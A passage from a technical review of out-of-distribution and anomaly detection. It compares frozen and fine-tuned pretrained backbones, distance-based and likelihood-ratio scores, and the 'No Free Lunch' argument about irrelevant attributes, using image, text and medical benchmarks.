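Uppaal and colleagues also found that frozen models were worse at classifying familiar texts. A linear layer on top of the frozen features classified at most 61% of them correctly after 100 epochs, while full fine-tuning reached 86% after ten. But with one form of fine-tuning, the Mahalanobis AUROC on the reasoning benchmark fell from 95.5% after one epoch to 91.9% after ten. A developer who needs both good classification and good detection of text from other sources might have to run two copies of the model or stop fine-tuning early.

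Larger language models may need fewer examples. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) found that cosine distance was among the best scores for both frozen and fine-tuned models. Cosine distance worked with one example per class, while Mahalanobis distance failed because covariance cannot be estimated from so few examples. Cosine distance is less informative for BERT-like models because their features tend to point in similar directions, but the larger models did not have this problem.

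### Using the frozen and the fine-tuned model together

A developer who has fine-tuned a language model usually still has the original. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, compare the probability that each of them gives to a text. If $\theta$ stands for the pretrained weights and $\theta'$ for the fine-tuned ones, the familiarity score is:

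$$S_{\text{LR}}(x) = \log p_{\theta'}(x) - \log p_{\theta}(x)$$

Suppose the pretrained model gives two requests the same log-probability of −40. Fine-tuning on a bank's customer requests raises it to −30 for a question about a credit card and lowers it to −42 for a question about geology. Subtracting the pretrained log-probability from the fine-tuned one gives scores of 10 and −2, so the detector ranks the credit card question as more likely to be in-distribution. Ren and colleagues used the same subtraction for bacterial DNA, but with a model trained on mutated sequences in place of the pretrained model.

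The subtraction matters because language models give short texts higher probabilities. With newsgroup posts as the familiar data and short film-review sentences as OOD, the fine-tuned model's probability alone gave an AUROC of 0.8%, so it ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. Using the difference between the two models raised the AUROC to 100%.

The method assumes that unfamiliar inputs still look like ordinary language. Spam text messages often break this assumption with deliberate misspellings, and on them the AUROC was 96.0% using the fine-tuned model's probability alone but 86.6% using the difference. On a set of company emails, switching from the probability alone to the difference raised the AUROC from 72.1% to 99.1%.

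CLINC150 makes it possible to compare several approaches, at least roughly. The results come from different papers, which may have split the data differently.

| Detector | Weights fine-tuned? | Class labels used? | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, label-free Mahalanobis | No | No | 79.1 |
| BERT, relative Mahalanobis | No | For the score only | 92.0 |
| Qwen3 (4 billion weights), label-free Mahalanobis | No | No | 90.3 |
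| Llama 2 (7 billion weights), difference in log-probability | Yes | No | 91.7 |
| BERT, class-wise Mahalanobis | Yes | Yes | 97.9 |

(Ren and colleagues reported the second and last rows.) The large models without labels all score about 91%, whether or not they were fine-tuned. A frozen BERT does about as well when its score uses labels. A BERT fine-tuned with labels does much better, although it is more than 30 times smaller than the Qwen3 model. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues also tested an older method that uses labels, which reached 98.2%. They suggest that labels are especially useful on CLINC150 because it has 150 familiar classes. On SNIPS, which has only five, their label-free method scored higher, 99.3% to 97.8%.

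Barkley and colleagues say that their frozen detectors rival or outperform methods that use fine-tuning and class labels. On CLINC150, this is true of the fine-tuned models they compared against, the best of which reached 82.1%, but not of these stronger results.

### How both findings can hold

Müller and Hein found that fine-tuning always improved detection on NINCO, while Barkley and colleagues found that a good detector doesn't need it. These findings are compatible because Müller and Hein compared each backbone with a fine-tuned version of itself, whereas Barkley and colleagues compared new frozen backbones with older fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning could help every backbone, and a strong enough frozen backbone could still beat a weaker fine-tuned one.

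How much fine-tuning helps also depends on the backbone. Müller and Hein used networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k labels, whose frozen features were often poorly suited to Mahalanobis distance. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were pretrained without labels on many more images. DINOv2's nearly equal results with and without fine-tuning suggest that ordinary fine-tuning adds less to such backbones, although Zhao and colleagues also used a different score and different test sets, which may explain part of the difference.

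The tests also differ in their categories and images. Müller and Hein's familiar data cover 1,000 categories, and their score uses a separate mean for each. Barkley and colleagues used at most 200 categories in their image tests and one mean for all of them. A single mean could work less well as the number of categories grows, because the region around it has to cover more kinds of object. Barkley and colleagues also left out noise and other synthetic images, on which Müller and Hein's frozen networks did worst.

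Researchers could settle the matter by comparing the small, base and large DINOv3 models with their own fine-tuned versions on the same familiar data, first ImageNet-200 and then ImageNet-1k. They would fine-tune with several learning rates and choose among them using only familiar validation images, since a developer often has no OOD examples. They would then test each model on NINCO, SSB-hard and the synthetic images. Including the ImageNet-21k transformers would show whether any difference from Müller and Hein's results came from the backbone.

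The comparison would also have to separate the effect of using labels from the effect of changing the weights. This requires scoring both the frozen and the fine-tuned models with label-free Mahalanobis distance and with the class-wise version. If the frozen models caught up when their score used labels, the advantage of fine-tuning would come from the labels, and a developer could get it without changing any weights. If they still lagged behind, the advantage would come from the change in the features.

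Distance scores are better suited to comparing features than maximum softmax probability (MSP), which also depends on how the final layer was trained. *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (2026) compared several ways of training that layer on identical frozen DINOv3 features and found that the choice affected detection. If one network outperforms another using MSP, the cause could therefore be a better final layer rather than better features.

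## The case that pretrained features can miss the anomaly that matters

In most of the tests so far, the unfamiliar input is an object from a new category. A detector may also need to notice something unusual about a familiar object, such as a scratch on a machine part. *No Free Lunch* (Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen, 2023) argues that richer features can make such anomalies harder to detect. The features of a large pretrained network capture shape, colour, pose, lighting, background and much else. If an anomaly is unusual in only one of these respects, ordinary variation in the others can hide it.

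In anomaly detection, the detector usually has only normal examples, without category labels, and must flag whatever deviates from them. Reiss and colleagues compare this to ranking the stones in a mine from most to least unusual, when one stone is the largest, another the hardest and a third the softest. Each property makes less difference to the ranking as more properties are counted.

### A theorem about irrelevant attributes

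The theorem describes a simple model in which each normal input $x$ has $d$ independent attributes, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. Anomalies follow the same distribution except that their first attribute is higher by $\Delta$. The detector is given the distribution of normal inputs but not which attribute will be abnormal, so it flags inputs with low density under that distribution. These are the inputs with a large squared norm, $\lVert x \rVert^2 = x_1^2 + \dots + x_d^2$, which in this model is also the squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean.

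For a normal input, each squared attribute has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2. The squared norm therefore has mean $d$ and variance $2d$, and for large $d$ it is approximately normally distributed. A false-alarm rate of $\alpha$ requires the threshold

$$t = d + y\sqrt{2d}, \qquad \text{where } 1-\Phi(y) = \alpha$$

and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

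For an anomaly, the first squared attribute has a mean of $1 + \Delta^2$ instead of 1. This raises the mean of the squared norm to $d + \Delta^2$ and its variance to $2d + 4\Delta^2$. (One line of the paper gives the mean as $2d + \Delta^2$, but the calculation that follows uses the correct value.) The share of anomalies above the threshold is then

$$\text{detection rate} \approx 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{y\sqrt{2d} - \Delta^2}{\sqrt{2d + 4\Delta^2}}\right)$$

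As $d$ grows, the anomalies' extra $\Delta^2$ stays the same while the spread of the squared norm increases. For large $d$, the advantage over flagging inputs at random is

$$\text{detection rate} - \alpha \approx \frac{\Delta^2}{\sqrt{2d}} \cdot \frac{e^{-y^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

It falls as $1/\sqrt{d}$, so four times as many attributes halve it.

Suppose $\Delta = 4$ and the false-alarm rate is 5%, which makes $y = 1.645$. With 100 attributes, normal inputs have an average squared norm of 100 and the threshold is about 123. Anomalies average 116, with a standard deviation of 16, so the detector catches about 33% of them. It catches about 83% with 10 attributes and 10% with 1,000. A detector that measured only the first attribute and flagged high values would catch 99% at the same false-alarm rate, however many other attributes there were. The anomaly is equally extreme in every case, but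 the squared norm gives every attribute the same weight, so normal variation in the others can hide it.

Real features are neither independent nor normally distributed, and Reiss and colleagues only hypothesise that the principle extends to them. The model is also biased towards large representations in one respect, because it assumes that the detector knows the mean and covariance exactly. Estimating them from a small dataset gets harder with more features, as with Xiao and colleagues' wider ResNet-50.

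Reiss and colleagues also give a small example with real data from the Pima dataset, which contains eight measurements, such as glucose and insulin levels, for people with and without diabetes. They treated healthy people as the normal data, used a nearest-neighbour score, and added the measurements one at a time, starting with the most relevant. Detection improved up to the fourth measurement and got worse with each of the remaining four. Some decline was likely because the least relevant measurements came last. Someone who didn't know which illness to expect could not have chosen that order.

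### Information that a distance score can't find

The main experiments use three image datasets: Cars3D (17,568 synthetic images of cars), RaFD (8,040 photographs of faces with posed expressions) and CelebA (photographs of celebrities). Each test treats one value of an attribute as normal and all its other values as anomalous. For example, if the normal images show faces with one expression, the detector has to flag faces with any other.

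Reiss and colleagues scored each set of features by the average distance to the ten nearest normal training images and by a linear probe. The probe is a linear classifier trained on the same features, using labelled examples of both normal and anomalous images. The table gives AUROC (%) for the nearest-neighbour method first and the linear probe second.

| Attribute | CSI, trained from scratch | Frozen ImageNet ResNet | DINO |
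|---|---|---|---|
| Cars: camera height | 69.8 / 88.2 | 79.5 / 88.6 | 77.4 / 83.7 |
| Cars: direction | 73.1 / 93.6 | 89.2 / 98.0 | 91.1 / 97.3 |
| Cars: model | 91.7 / 86.5 | 99.7 / 99.9 | 99.9 / 99.9 |
| RaFD: head angle | 89.2 / 95.2 | 98.2 / 100 | 99.9 / 100 |
| RaFD: identity | 83.2 / 85.2 | 98.2 / 99.9 | 100 / 100 |
| RaFD: expression | 53.8 / 66.0 | 57.2 / 82.3 | 60.0 / 89.2 |
| CelebA: hair colour | 50.2 / 80.9 | 56.9 / 84.5 | 58.5 / 87.1 |
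| CelebA: hair style | 51.1 / 79.5 | 54.4 / 81.6 | 55.3 / 84.6 |
| CelebA: beard style | 50.8 / 87.8 | 57.6 / 91.5 | 60.6 / 94.2 |

With DINO features, the nearest-neighbour score detects an unfamiliar person perfectly but is not much better than chance on an unfamiliar expression. The linear probe reaches 89.2% on expression, so the features do encode it. But pictures of different people are far apart in feature space whatever their expressions, and these larger distances obscure the differences in expression.

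The gap between the two scores measures this effect only roughly. The probe's training data include the kind of anomaly in the test, an advantage that a real detector often lacks. An attribute can also be hard to find because the features encode it only weakly, even if there are few other attributes. A Mahalanobis score, which rescales the features, might be less prone to this problem, but Reiss and colleagues did not use one in these tests.

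DINO features held the most information about faces, judging by the linear probe, and they also gave better nearest-neighbour results on faces than the other two feature sets in the table, so these results don't show that richer features make detection worse. CSI did worse than the frozen ImageNet network on all nine attributes. On expression, even the linear probe reached only 66.0% with CSI features, so much of the information was probably missing from them. The experiments therefore count against unguided scores more than against pretraining, and they don't support training from scratch.

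### Labels as guidance

Labels can help if the detector fails because it has no information about which attribute matters. Reiss and colleagues tested this in a harder setting, where one value of the attribute was anomalous and all the others were normal. Following Fort and colleagues' method, they fine-tuned a pretrained network to classify the normal images by the relevant attribute, then repeated the experiment with labels for a different attribute. The table gives the nearest-neighbour AUROC (%).

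| Anomalous attribute | Frozen, no labels | Fine-tuned on a different attribute | Fine-tuned on this attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars: camera height | 58.5 | 55.6 | 69.1 |
| Cars: direction | 82.4 | 70.3 | 84.1 |
| Cars: model | 87.9 | 67.1 | 96.8 |
| RaFD: head angle | 97.7 | 99.8 | 100 |
| RaFD: identity | 97.5 | 72.8 | 99.9 |
| RaFD: expression | 54.7 | 55.3 | 70.8 |
| CelebA: hair colour | 50.1 | 54.2 | 58.6 |
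| CelebA: hair style | 51.4 | 52.4 | 55.5 |
| CelebA: beard style | 61.0 | 64.9 | 71.7 |

Fine-tuning on labels for the attribute that made an input anomalous improved detection in all nine tests, but labels for a different attribute made it worse in four. For example, a network fine-tuned on head angle became much worse at detecting an unfamiliar person, presumably because it had learned to give different people similar features when they faced the same way.

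This suggests that a small labelled dataset can help even if it is too small to train a good backbone. The pretrained network can supply the features, while the labels indicate which differences between inputs matter. In the toy model, labels that narrowed 1,000 attributes to the right 10 would raise detection from 10% to 83%. The detector could use the labels by fine-tuning the network or, if the features are frozen, by computing a score such as the class-wise Mahalanobis distance.

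Category labels help a detector only with anomalies that differ from normal data in the way the categories differ from each other. CIFAR-100 labels should help it recognise that an airplane is a new kind of object. But they don't record damage, so fine-tuning on them could make a cracked rocket harder to tell from an intact one.

### Medical images

Surgical video provides a real example of labels directing a network away from an anomaly. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise instruments in gallbladder operations, using only smoke-free frames. They tested whether 24 post-hoc scores could separate clear frames from smoky ones. The AUROC was 32% with MSP and 34% with the nearest-neighbour score, so both usually ranked smoky frames as more familiar than clear ones.

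Gutbrod and colleagues think the network records little about smoke because smoke often fills parts of the image that contain no instruments. They expect smoke to have more effect on a network trained to recognise organs. Whether missing smoke is a problem depends on the detector's purpose. A detector that ignores smoke is fine if the classifier still names the instrument correctly, but it could not warn a surgical team that the view was deteriorating.

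The benchmark also covers brain scans and cells in tissue samples. Across the near-OOD tests in all three fields, AUROC averaged 53.2% with MSP, 71.6% with nearest neighbours and 78.6% with the class-wise Mahalanobis score. When the surgical classifier labelled an instrument a "grasper", its average confidence was 79% on familiar data but 94% on pictures of robotic surgery from another dataset. Gutbrod and colleagues found that feature-based scores tended to do better on medical images, while scores based on logits or probabilities did better on ImageNet.

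A version of the Mahalanobis score that combines several network layers averaged 96.1%, but this figure is misleading. The method uses OOD examples to weight the layers, and the early layers respond strongly to colour and texture, which differ between scanners. It separated the tissue samples almost perfectly when both the cell type and the scanner were new. It did much worse when only the cell type was new, although the cell type is probably what matters to a pathologist.

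All the networks in *OpenMIBOOD* started from pretrained weights, so the benchmark can't show whether pretraining helped. *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning in Medical Imaging* (Bundele, Sarıtaş and colleagues, 2024) compared random and ImageNet starting weights for eight self-supervised methods on collections of medical images. Each network trained without labels on one collection, then had to separate it from the others using the class-wise Mahalanobis distance. The table gives AUROC (%) averaged over the eight methods.

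| Familiar data | ResNet-50, random start | ResNet-50, ImageNet start | ViT-Small, random start | ViT-Small, ImageNet start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All collections | 89.6 | 88.5 | 94.1 | 92.4 |
| Breast ultrasound only | 73.5 | 95.6 | 89.8 | 98.1 |
| All except breast ultrasound | 91.4 | 87.7 | 94.6 | 91.8 |

Starting from ImageNet weights made little difference to out-of-distribution detection on average, because a large benefit for breast ultrasound, which has only 780 images, offset a loss of about three points across the other collections. Classification accuracy, however, generally improved with ImageNet weights, the reverse of the pattern Hendrycks and colleagues had described.

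These results are among the best evidence for training on the target data, but they have limits. The ImageNet networks were also trained on the medical images before the test, so the experiment doesn't cover frozen general features. Most of the OOD images were a different kind of medical picture, such as blood cells when the training images showed retinas, so the test is weak evidence about detecting unknown diseases. ImageNet-1k is also far smaller than the datasets used to train DINOv2 and DINOv3.

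*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) compares diffusion-based detectors trained on general, related and in-distribution images. A model trained on ImageNet performed much worse than one trained on the in-distribution blood-cell images. A model trained on 90,000 medical images of a different type, from PathMNIST, did better than both. Combining many types of medical image for training often made detection worse.

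Bundele and colleagues found the reverse for their self-supervised networks. Training on a mixture of body scans, chest X-rays and tissue images improved OOD detection, while combining three sets of similar body scans usually reduced it. The two studies use different kinds of model, so there may be no general rule about how varied medical pretraining should be. Both suggest that pretraining on medical images can work better than pretraining on everyday photographs, at least when there are enough medical images.

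### Leaves and factory products

A score also missed useful information in a study of apple leaves. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) fine-tuned an ImageNet ResNet-18 on 8,527 leaf pictures in five classes, four of them diseases. The classifier reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) of 93%. But with MSP, its AUROC was only 48% for detecting pictures of cars and 42% for flowers.

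With the same features, the distance to the five nearest training images gave 81% on flowers. (Shah's comparison of those two scores gives MSP as 58% rather than 42%, but the gap is large either way.) A simple distance detected flowers that the classifier's probabilities missed, whereas in Reiss and colleagues' tests a distance score failed. A flower probably differs from a leaf in many ways, so its distance from the training images is large even if no single attribute stands out. By the same reasoning, an unknown leaf disease would be a harder test, but Shah did not include one.

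Shah also fine-tuned the classifier with 1,600 pictures of other objects as known outliers, training it to give familiar inputs larger logits than outliers. This raised AUROC on flowers to 95%. The nearest-neighbour score rose too, from 81% to 98%, so the training changed the features as well as the final layer. Outlier exposure from random starting weights did not train stably on a dataset of this size. This favours pretrained weights, although Shah could run only small searches for good settings.

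General pretrained features do very well in factory inspection, although they might be expected to miss a scratch because it leaves an object's category unchanged. *How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?* (Yi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors on two collections of product photographs, MVTec AD and VisA. The best detectors with frozen DINOv2 features reached an image-level AUROC of 99.2% on MVTec AD and 98.2% on VisA. An autoencoder trained from scratch to reproduce pictures of normal products reached 69.1% and 78.0%.

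Yi and colleagues also built a detector from a small, untrained network with random weights. It records the mean and covariance of the features at each position in the normal pictures, then measures the Mahalanobis distance of a new picture's features at the same position. The detector reached 92.9% on MVTec AD and 87.3% on VisA. PaDiM, an older detector that scores positions in much the same way but uses ImageNet features, reached 96.7% and 90.6%, so pretraining seems to account for only about three or four points of its performance.

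The untrained detector beat SPADE, a nearest-neighbour detector that uses pretrained features and scored about 80% on both collections. How a detector compares images can therefore matter more than where its features come from. Scoring each position separately is a form of guidance, because it assumes that defects are local. A scratch that barely changes the features of a whole picture can produce extreme features at one position.

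Developers can also tailor the pretraining itself to defects. *ADPretrain* (2025) describes features pretrained for industrial anomalies, which improved existing detectors. The improvement was larger when the detectors had less training data or when their training data contained some mislabelled defects.

### When nobody knows what to look for

In *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection*, Hoshen (2023) concludes from the theorem he helped to prove that a good detector should use the smallest set of attributes that includes the abnormal one. In his example, a collection of bird photographs, the anomalies are birds with very long beaks. The features have to include beak length, but if they also capture species, pose and background, variation in those can obscure it. The developer doesn't know in advance that beaks will matter, so they have to choose the attributes using prior assumptions.

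Such assumptions are often available. Hoshen describes a detector for security cameras that uses only the type of object, its speed and people's poses. For boxes that should hold two screws, two washers and two nuts, a detector can compare the number of each part and ignore how they are arranged. Both approaches worked better than more complicated ones.

Scientific discovery is harder, because the most interesting anomalies may be ones nobody expected. *Enabling New Discoveries with Machine Learning* (2026) describes a 2021 astronomy study that represented galaxies by fitting ellipses to their light. These features captured shape but could never have revealed a galaxy with an unusual colour. The same article reports that features from pretrained networks have proved useful for finding anomalies in galaxy images and in records of how objects change in brightness. Broad features like these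 may make an anomaly harder to find, but without excluding it completely as narrow features can.

Hoshen also concludes that no single pretrained representation can suit every anomaly detection task. This holds if the detector weights all the features the same way for every task. But in Reiss and colleagues' experiments, a linear probe on DINO features reached at least 83% on all nine attributes, so one backbone could serve many tasks if a separate step selected the relevant features for each. Making that selection without examples of the anomaly is hard.

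### Why progress with scale does not refute the theorem

One objection is that detectors have kept improving as networks have grown. Hoshen himself reports that AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose from about 65% to nearly 99% in five years, mostly because of better features. Larger DINOv3 models were also better at detecting new object classes.

The theorem is consistent with this because it assumes that the anomaly's shift $\Delta$ stays constant as irrelevant attributes are added, whereas a better network can also increase the shift. In the toy model, going from 10 attributes to 1,000 lowers detection from 83% to 10% if the shift stays at 4, but raises it to 92% if the shift grows to 12. To keep the same advantage, the shift only has to grow with the fourth root of the number of attributes. The small DINOv3 model has 384 features and the large one has 1,024, so if each feature counted as one attribute,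 a shift about 28% larger would be enough.

There is good reason to expect pretrained features to shift more for new objects than for other changes, because ImageNet's labels are mostly names of objects and much of DINOv2's training data resembles ImageNet. Such pretraining already steers the features towards differences between objects, which are what benchmarks with new object classes test. Success on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that the features will also detect an unusual facial expression or smoke.

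A more informative test would repeat Reiss and colleagues' experiments with the small, base and large DINOv3 models, using both nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores. If detection of unusual expressions rose well above 60% without labels, the theorem would still be true, but irrelevant attributes would be less of a practical obstacle than it implies. If only the linear probe improved, the larger networks' features would contain more information about each face, but unusual expressions would be no easier to detect without labels.

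## What in pretraining produces the gain

Pretrained networks usually detect unfamiliar objects better than networks trained from scratch, but it isn't clear why. One explanation is pretraining exposure, meaning that the pretraining data already included the supposed outliers. If so, the gain should appear only on outlier classes that occur in that data. Another explanation is that training on a broader dataset produces features that suit objects in general, which predicts a gain even on classes absent from pretraining. The gain may also come from higher accuracy or better training settings that happen to accompany pretraining. In that case, a network trained only on the target data should detect outliers equally well once it has both.

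The answer matters most to developers who expect truly new inputs, because breadth would still help them and exposure would not.

### Outliers from classes the backbone has met

In *Can Pre-Trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of exposure directly. They froze backbones pretrained on ImageNet-1k and trained a linear layer to classify CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or one of two other datasets. As outliers they used ImageNet validation and test images from ImageNet-1k categories absent from the target dataset, so the backbones had trained on the categories but not on those images.

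The table gives AUROC (%) for four ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet photographs with or without their labels, using CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and MSP as the score. BYOL, SwAV and MoCo v2 are self-supervised methods, which don't use the labels. ImageNet-30 contains the exposed outliers, while iNaturalist and SUN contain similar-looking photographs that show none of the ImageNet-1k categories. The last column repeats the ImageNet-30 test after fine-tuning all the weights.

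| Pretraining | ImageNet-30 | iNaturalist | SUN | ImageNet-30, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 95.8 | 87.3 | 89.9 | 97.1 |
| BYOL | 86.0 | 83.6 | 88.4 | 95.7 |
| SwAV | 81.1 | 87.5 | 88.7 | 94.2 |
| MoCo v2 | 69.4 | 73.8 | 78.7 | 93.0 |

The exposed outliers were six to eight points easier to detect than the others for the network pretrained with labels, as the exposure explanation predicts, but six to eight points harder for SwAV. All four networks received the same pictures, so the difficulty of the pictures can't explain the reversal.

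Miyai and colleagues think the reason is how the backbones arrange the exposed classes. Pretraining with labels pulls pictures of the same category together, so each exposed class forms a compact group that is likely to lie outside the regions the linear layer assigns to the target classes. Self-supervised pretraining doesn't pull categories together in this way, so the exposed classes are more scattered and some of their pictures land inside those regions. They illustrate this with a diagram but don't measure how compact the classes are.

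Labels could also have helped without exposure to the outliers. ImageNet's labels name objects, so a network trained on them may be good at separating objects, even objects that were not in its training data. The unexposed outliers in the table are plants and scenery, so they don't test this possibility. A better comparison would use everyday objects that are missing from the pretraining data.

The gap between pretraining methods was even wider for small vision transformers with CIFAR-100 as the target. The transformer pretrained with labels reached an AUROC of 89.5% on ImageNet-30, while DINO reached 56.6% despite classifying CIFAR-100 slightly more accurately. MoCo v2 was at chance with MSP and fell to 35% with a logit-based score. DICE, a score that ignores the less important features, raised SwAV from 72% to 97% but MoCo v2 only to 64%.

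CLIP had the same weakness. A linear layer on its frozen features classified CIFAR-100 more accurately than one on a supervised transformer of the same size (82.4% to 80.3%), but CLIP's AUROC on ImageNet-30 was only 68.0%, compared with 93.4% for the supervised transformer. CLIP's web training images probably included the ImageNet-30 categories many times, which suggests that exposure to a class isn't enough to make it easy to detect.

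Full fine-tuning removed most of the differences between the networks. The gap between MoCo v2 and the network pretrained with labels shrank from 26 points to four, which Miyai and colleagues attribute to the backbone forgetting what it had learned about the exposed classes. Forgetting could explain why the self-supervised networks improved, since what they had learned about those classes had hurt their performance. But it should also have reduced the advantage of the network pretrained with labels, whose score instead rose from 95.8% to 97.1%. Exposure therefore seems a weak explanation for the gains of fully fine-tuned networks, at least in this test.

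Nearest-neighbour distance on the frozen features gave almost 100% for every backbone when CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 was the target. That may partly reflect image sharpness, because enlarging the small CIFAR pictures blurred them, while the ImageNet pictures were ordinary photographs. With CIFAR-100 as the outliers for CIFAR-10, where both sides are equally blurred, the nearest-neighbour score reached only 77% to 84%, and MSP did better on every ResNet. But sharpness can't fully explain the result, since the nearest-neighbour score also raised MoCo v2 from 85.4% to 96.4% on Caltech-101, whose images are ordinary photographs. The features therefore contained the information needed to detect exposed outliers, which the classifier's probabilities did not reflect.

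### When the test pictures come from the pretraining collection

The backbone may even have trained on the test pictures themselves, which is a stronger form of exposure. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) came across a likely case in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They evaluated 54 classifiers with ImageNet-1k as the in-distribution data and MSP as the score. The classifiers covered nine architectures and six kinds of pretraining, from none to a billion Instagram pictures.

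Among the weaker classifiers, AUROC rose almost linearly with accuracy. Above about 75% accuracy, the two were less closely related and the pretraining data made more difference. This was most striking for a group of transformers and ConvNeXt networks (a modern kind of convolutional network) pretrained on ImageNet-21k. On ImageNet-OOD, their AUROC was much higher than that of models with nearly the same accuracy.

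ImageNet-OOD consists of ImageNet-21k pictures whose categories don't overlap with ImageNet-1k. These networks had therefore trained on labelled examples of the outlier categories, perhaps including many of the same pictures. Li and colleagues treat this as an edge case and note that pretraining on examples similar to the outliers makes MSP work better. But ImageNet-21k is also broader than ImageNet-1k, so we can't tell from the jump alone whether the networks benefited from training on these particular categories or on more categories.

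Results from Rozumnyi and colleagues help separate the two. For each classifier and OOD dataset, they report the lowest FPR95 that any of 21 post-hoc scores achieved. The table compares a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet-1k, a linear layer on a frozen DINOv3 with 7 billion weights, and EVA02-L, a transformer pretrained without labels and then trained on the labels of ImageNet-21k and ImageNet-1k.

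| OOD dataset | ResNet-50 | DINOv3 | EVA02-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 31.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| OpenImage-O | 44.9 | 8.6 | 5.8 |
| NINCO | 59.4 | 18.1 | 16.9 |
| ImageNet-O | 69.2 | 30.6 | 18.0 |
| ImageNet-OOD | 64.1 | 38.4 | 18.8 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 80.2 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

EVA02-L and DINOv3 are within three points of each other on four of the six datasets. EVA02-L leads by 13 points on ImageNet-O and 20 on ImageNet-OOD, the two datasets whose pictures come from ImageNet-21k. Most of NINCO's categories are also in ImageNet-21k, but its pictures come from elsewhere, and EVA02-L leads by only about one point on it. This suggests that training on the same pictures, or on others from the same collection, matters more than training on the same categories.

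The evidence is only suggestive, because the two networks differ in size, architecture and training. EVA02-L also leads by nine points on Species, a dataset of living things that is not in the table. But the pattern is a good reason to discount results on ImageNet-O and ImageNet-OOD for any network trained on ImageNet-21k.

### Is exposure a flaw or a benefit?

Whether pretraining exposure is a flaw in a test depends on whether it would also exist in use. Exposure to the test pictures is a flaw, because a deployed classifier almost always receives new pictures. Exposure to the classes is harder to judge. If someone uploads a photograph of a toaster to a plant identification app, the backbone was probably pretrained on thousands of pictures of toasters, and the developer can legitimately benefit from that. Miyai and colleagues point out that people may also upload pictures from the web to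 confuse a classifier, and those could be pictures it was pretrained on.

A system meant to notice a new disease or a newly released product is different, because the pretraining data cannot have included anything like its most important inputs. Suppose a detector catches 90% of outliers from exposed classes and 60% of outliers from other classes. It catches 87% of outliers in the plant app if nine in ten are everyday objects, but only 63% in a laboratory where nine in ten are new to science. A benchmark made up only of exposed classes would put the detection rate at 90% for both uses.

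Researchers could avoid the problem by reporting results for exposed and unexposed classes separately. This is possible for ImageNet-21k because its categories are listed, but it is much harder for CLIP or DINOv3, whose pretraining images have no category labels. Miyai and colleagues had to assume that most natural photographs count as exposed for CLIP.

### Evidence for broader data

A network trained on only a few classes can fail to learn the features that would separate them from a new one. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 categories (airplanes, cats and trucks) and tested it on dogs. The network classified its own three categories with 95% accuracy, but its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped its features for cats, and the Mahalanobis score reached only 53.7%. Nothing in the training had required the network to learn how cats differ from dogs. A network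 pretrained on hundreds of kinds of animal has to learn many such differences, and some of them should also apply to animals that weren't in its training data.

The best direct evidence that broader pretraining helps comes from Rozumnyi and colleagues, who tested 30 classifiers on Fi-ImageNet-1k. These include seven pairs in which both classifiers have the same architecture, but only one was pretrained on ImageNet-21k before the final training on ImageNet-1k. The table gives the lowest FPR95 (%) across the 21 scores and the gain in classification accuracy (percentage points).

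| Architecture | ImageNet-1k only | With ImageNet-21k | Reduction | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 79.7 | 69.0 | 10.7 | 4.7 |
| BiT ResNet-101 | 82.4 | 75.4 | 7.0 | 4.2 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 76.0 | 69.2 | 6.8 | 1.5 |
| SwinV2-B | 76.9 | 73.3 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 76.9 | 75.1 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| DeiT3-B, larger images | 78.6 | 77.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| DeiT3-B, smaller images | 80.8 | 79.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

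Pretraining on ImageNet-21k lowered FPR95 in all seven pairs, by 4.7 points on average. With only 655 outlier pictures, each figure has a standard error of almost two points, so the three smallest reductions could be noise. AUROC rose more evenly, by 2.9 to 6.8 points. The direction of the effect agrees with Müller and Hein's comparison of transformers on NINCO.

Fi-ImageNet-1k suits this question well because its outliers come from the ImageNet-1k validation set. They were collected in the same way as the in-distribution pictures, so a detector can't rely much on differences in sharpness or style. But it doesn't break down results by exposure, meaning whether the outlier classes appeared in the pretraining data. Many of its 522 outlier classes, such as the tayra (a relative of the weasel) and the black-footed cat, may well occur in ImageNet-21k, and the seven pairs would then measure exposure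 and breadth together. Bitterwolf and colleagues did split NINCO by exposure, but one side had only nine categories.

Two CLIP backbones in the study show that the number of pretraining images does not explain the gain. Both were pretrained on at least hundreds of millions of captioned images, but after fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k each had an FPR95 of 77.1%, compared with an average of 79.0% for networks trained on ImageNet-1k alone. Adding a stage of training on ImageNet-12k, a labelled subset of ImageNet-21k, lowered the CLIP networks' FPR95 by another 3.4 points on average, while their accuracy rose by less than one point.

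CLIP's pretraining data is already much more varied than ImageNet-12k, so variety can't explain that second improvement. A more likely cause is the labels for thousands of fine-grained categories, which train a network to distinguish a weasel from a tayra, as captions seldom do. This fits what Miyai and colleagues found about labels, although the improvement could still come from exposure to the outliers, if the added categories include them.

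### A benchmark with room left

The pretraining gain also depends on how hard the benchmark is. EVA02-L's FPR95 is 42.5 points lower than the ResNet-50's on NINCO, but only 15.2 points lower on Fi-ImageNet-1k. On iNaturalist plants, every pretrained network that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested in detail has an FPR95 below 2%, so that dataset is no longer useful for comparing them.

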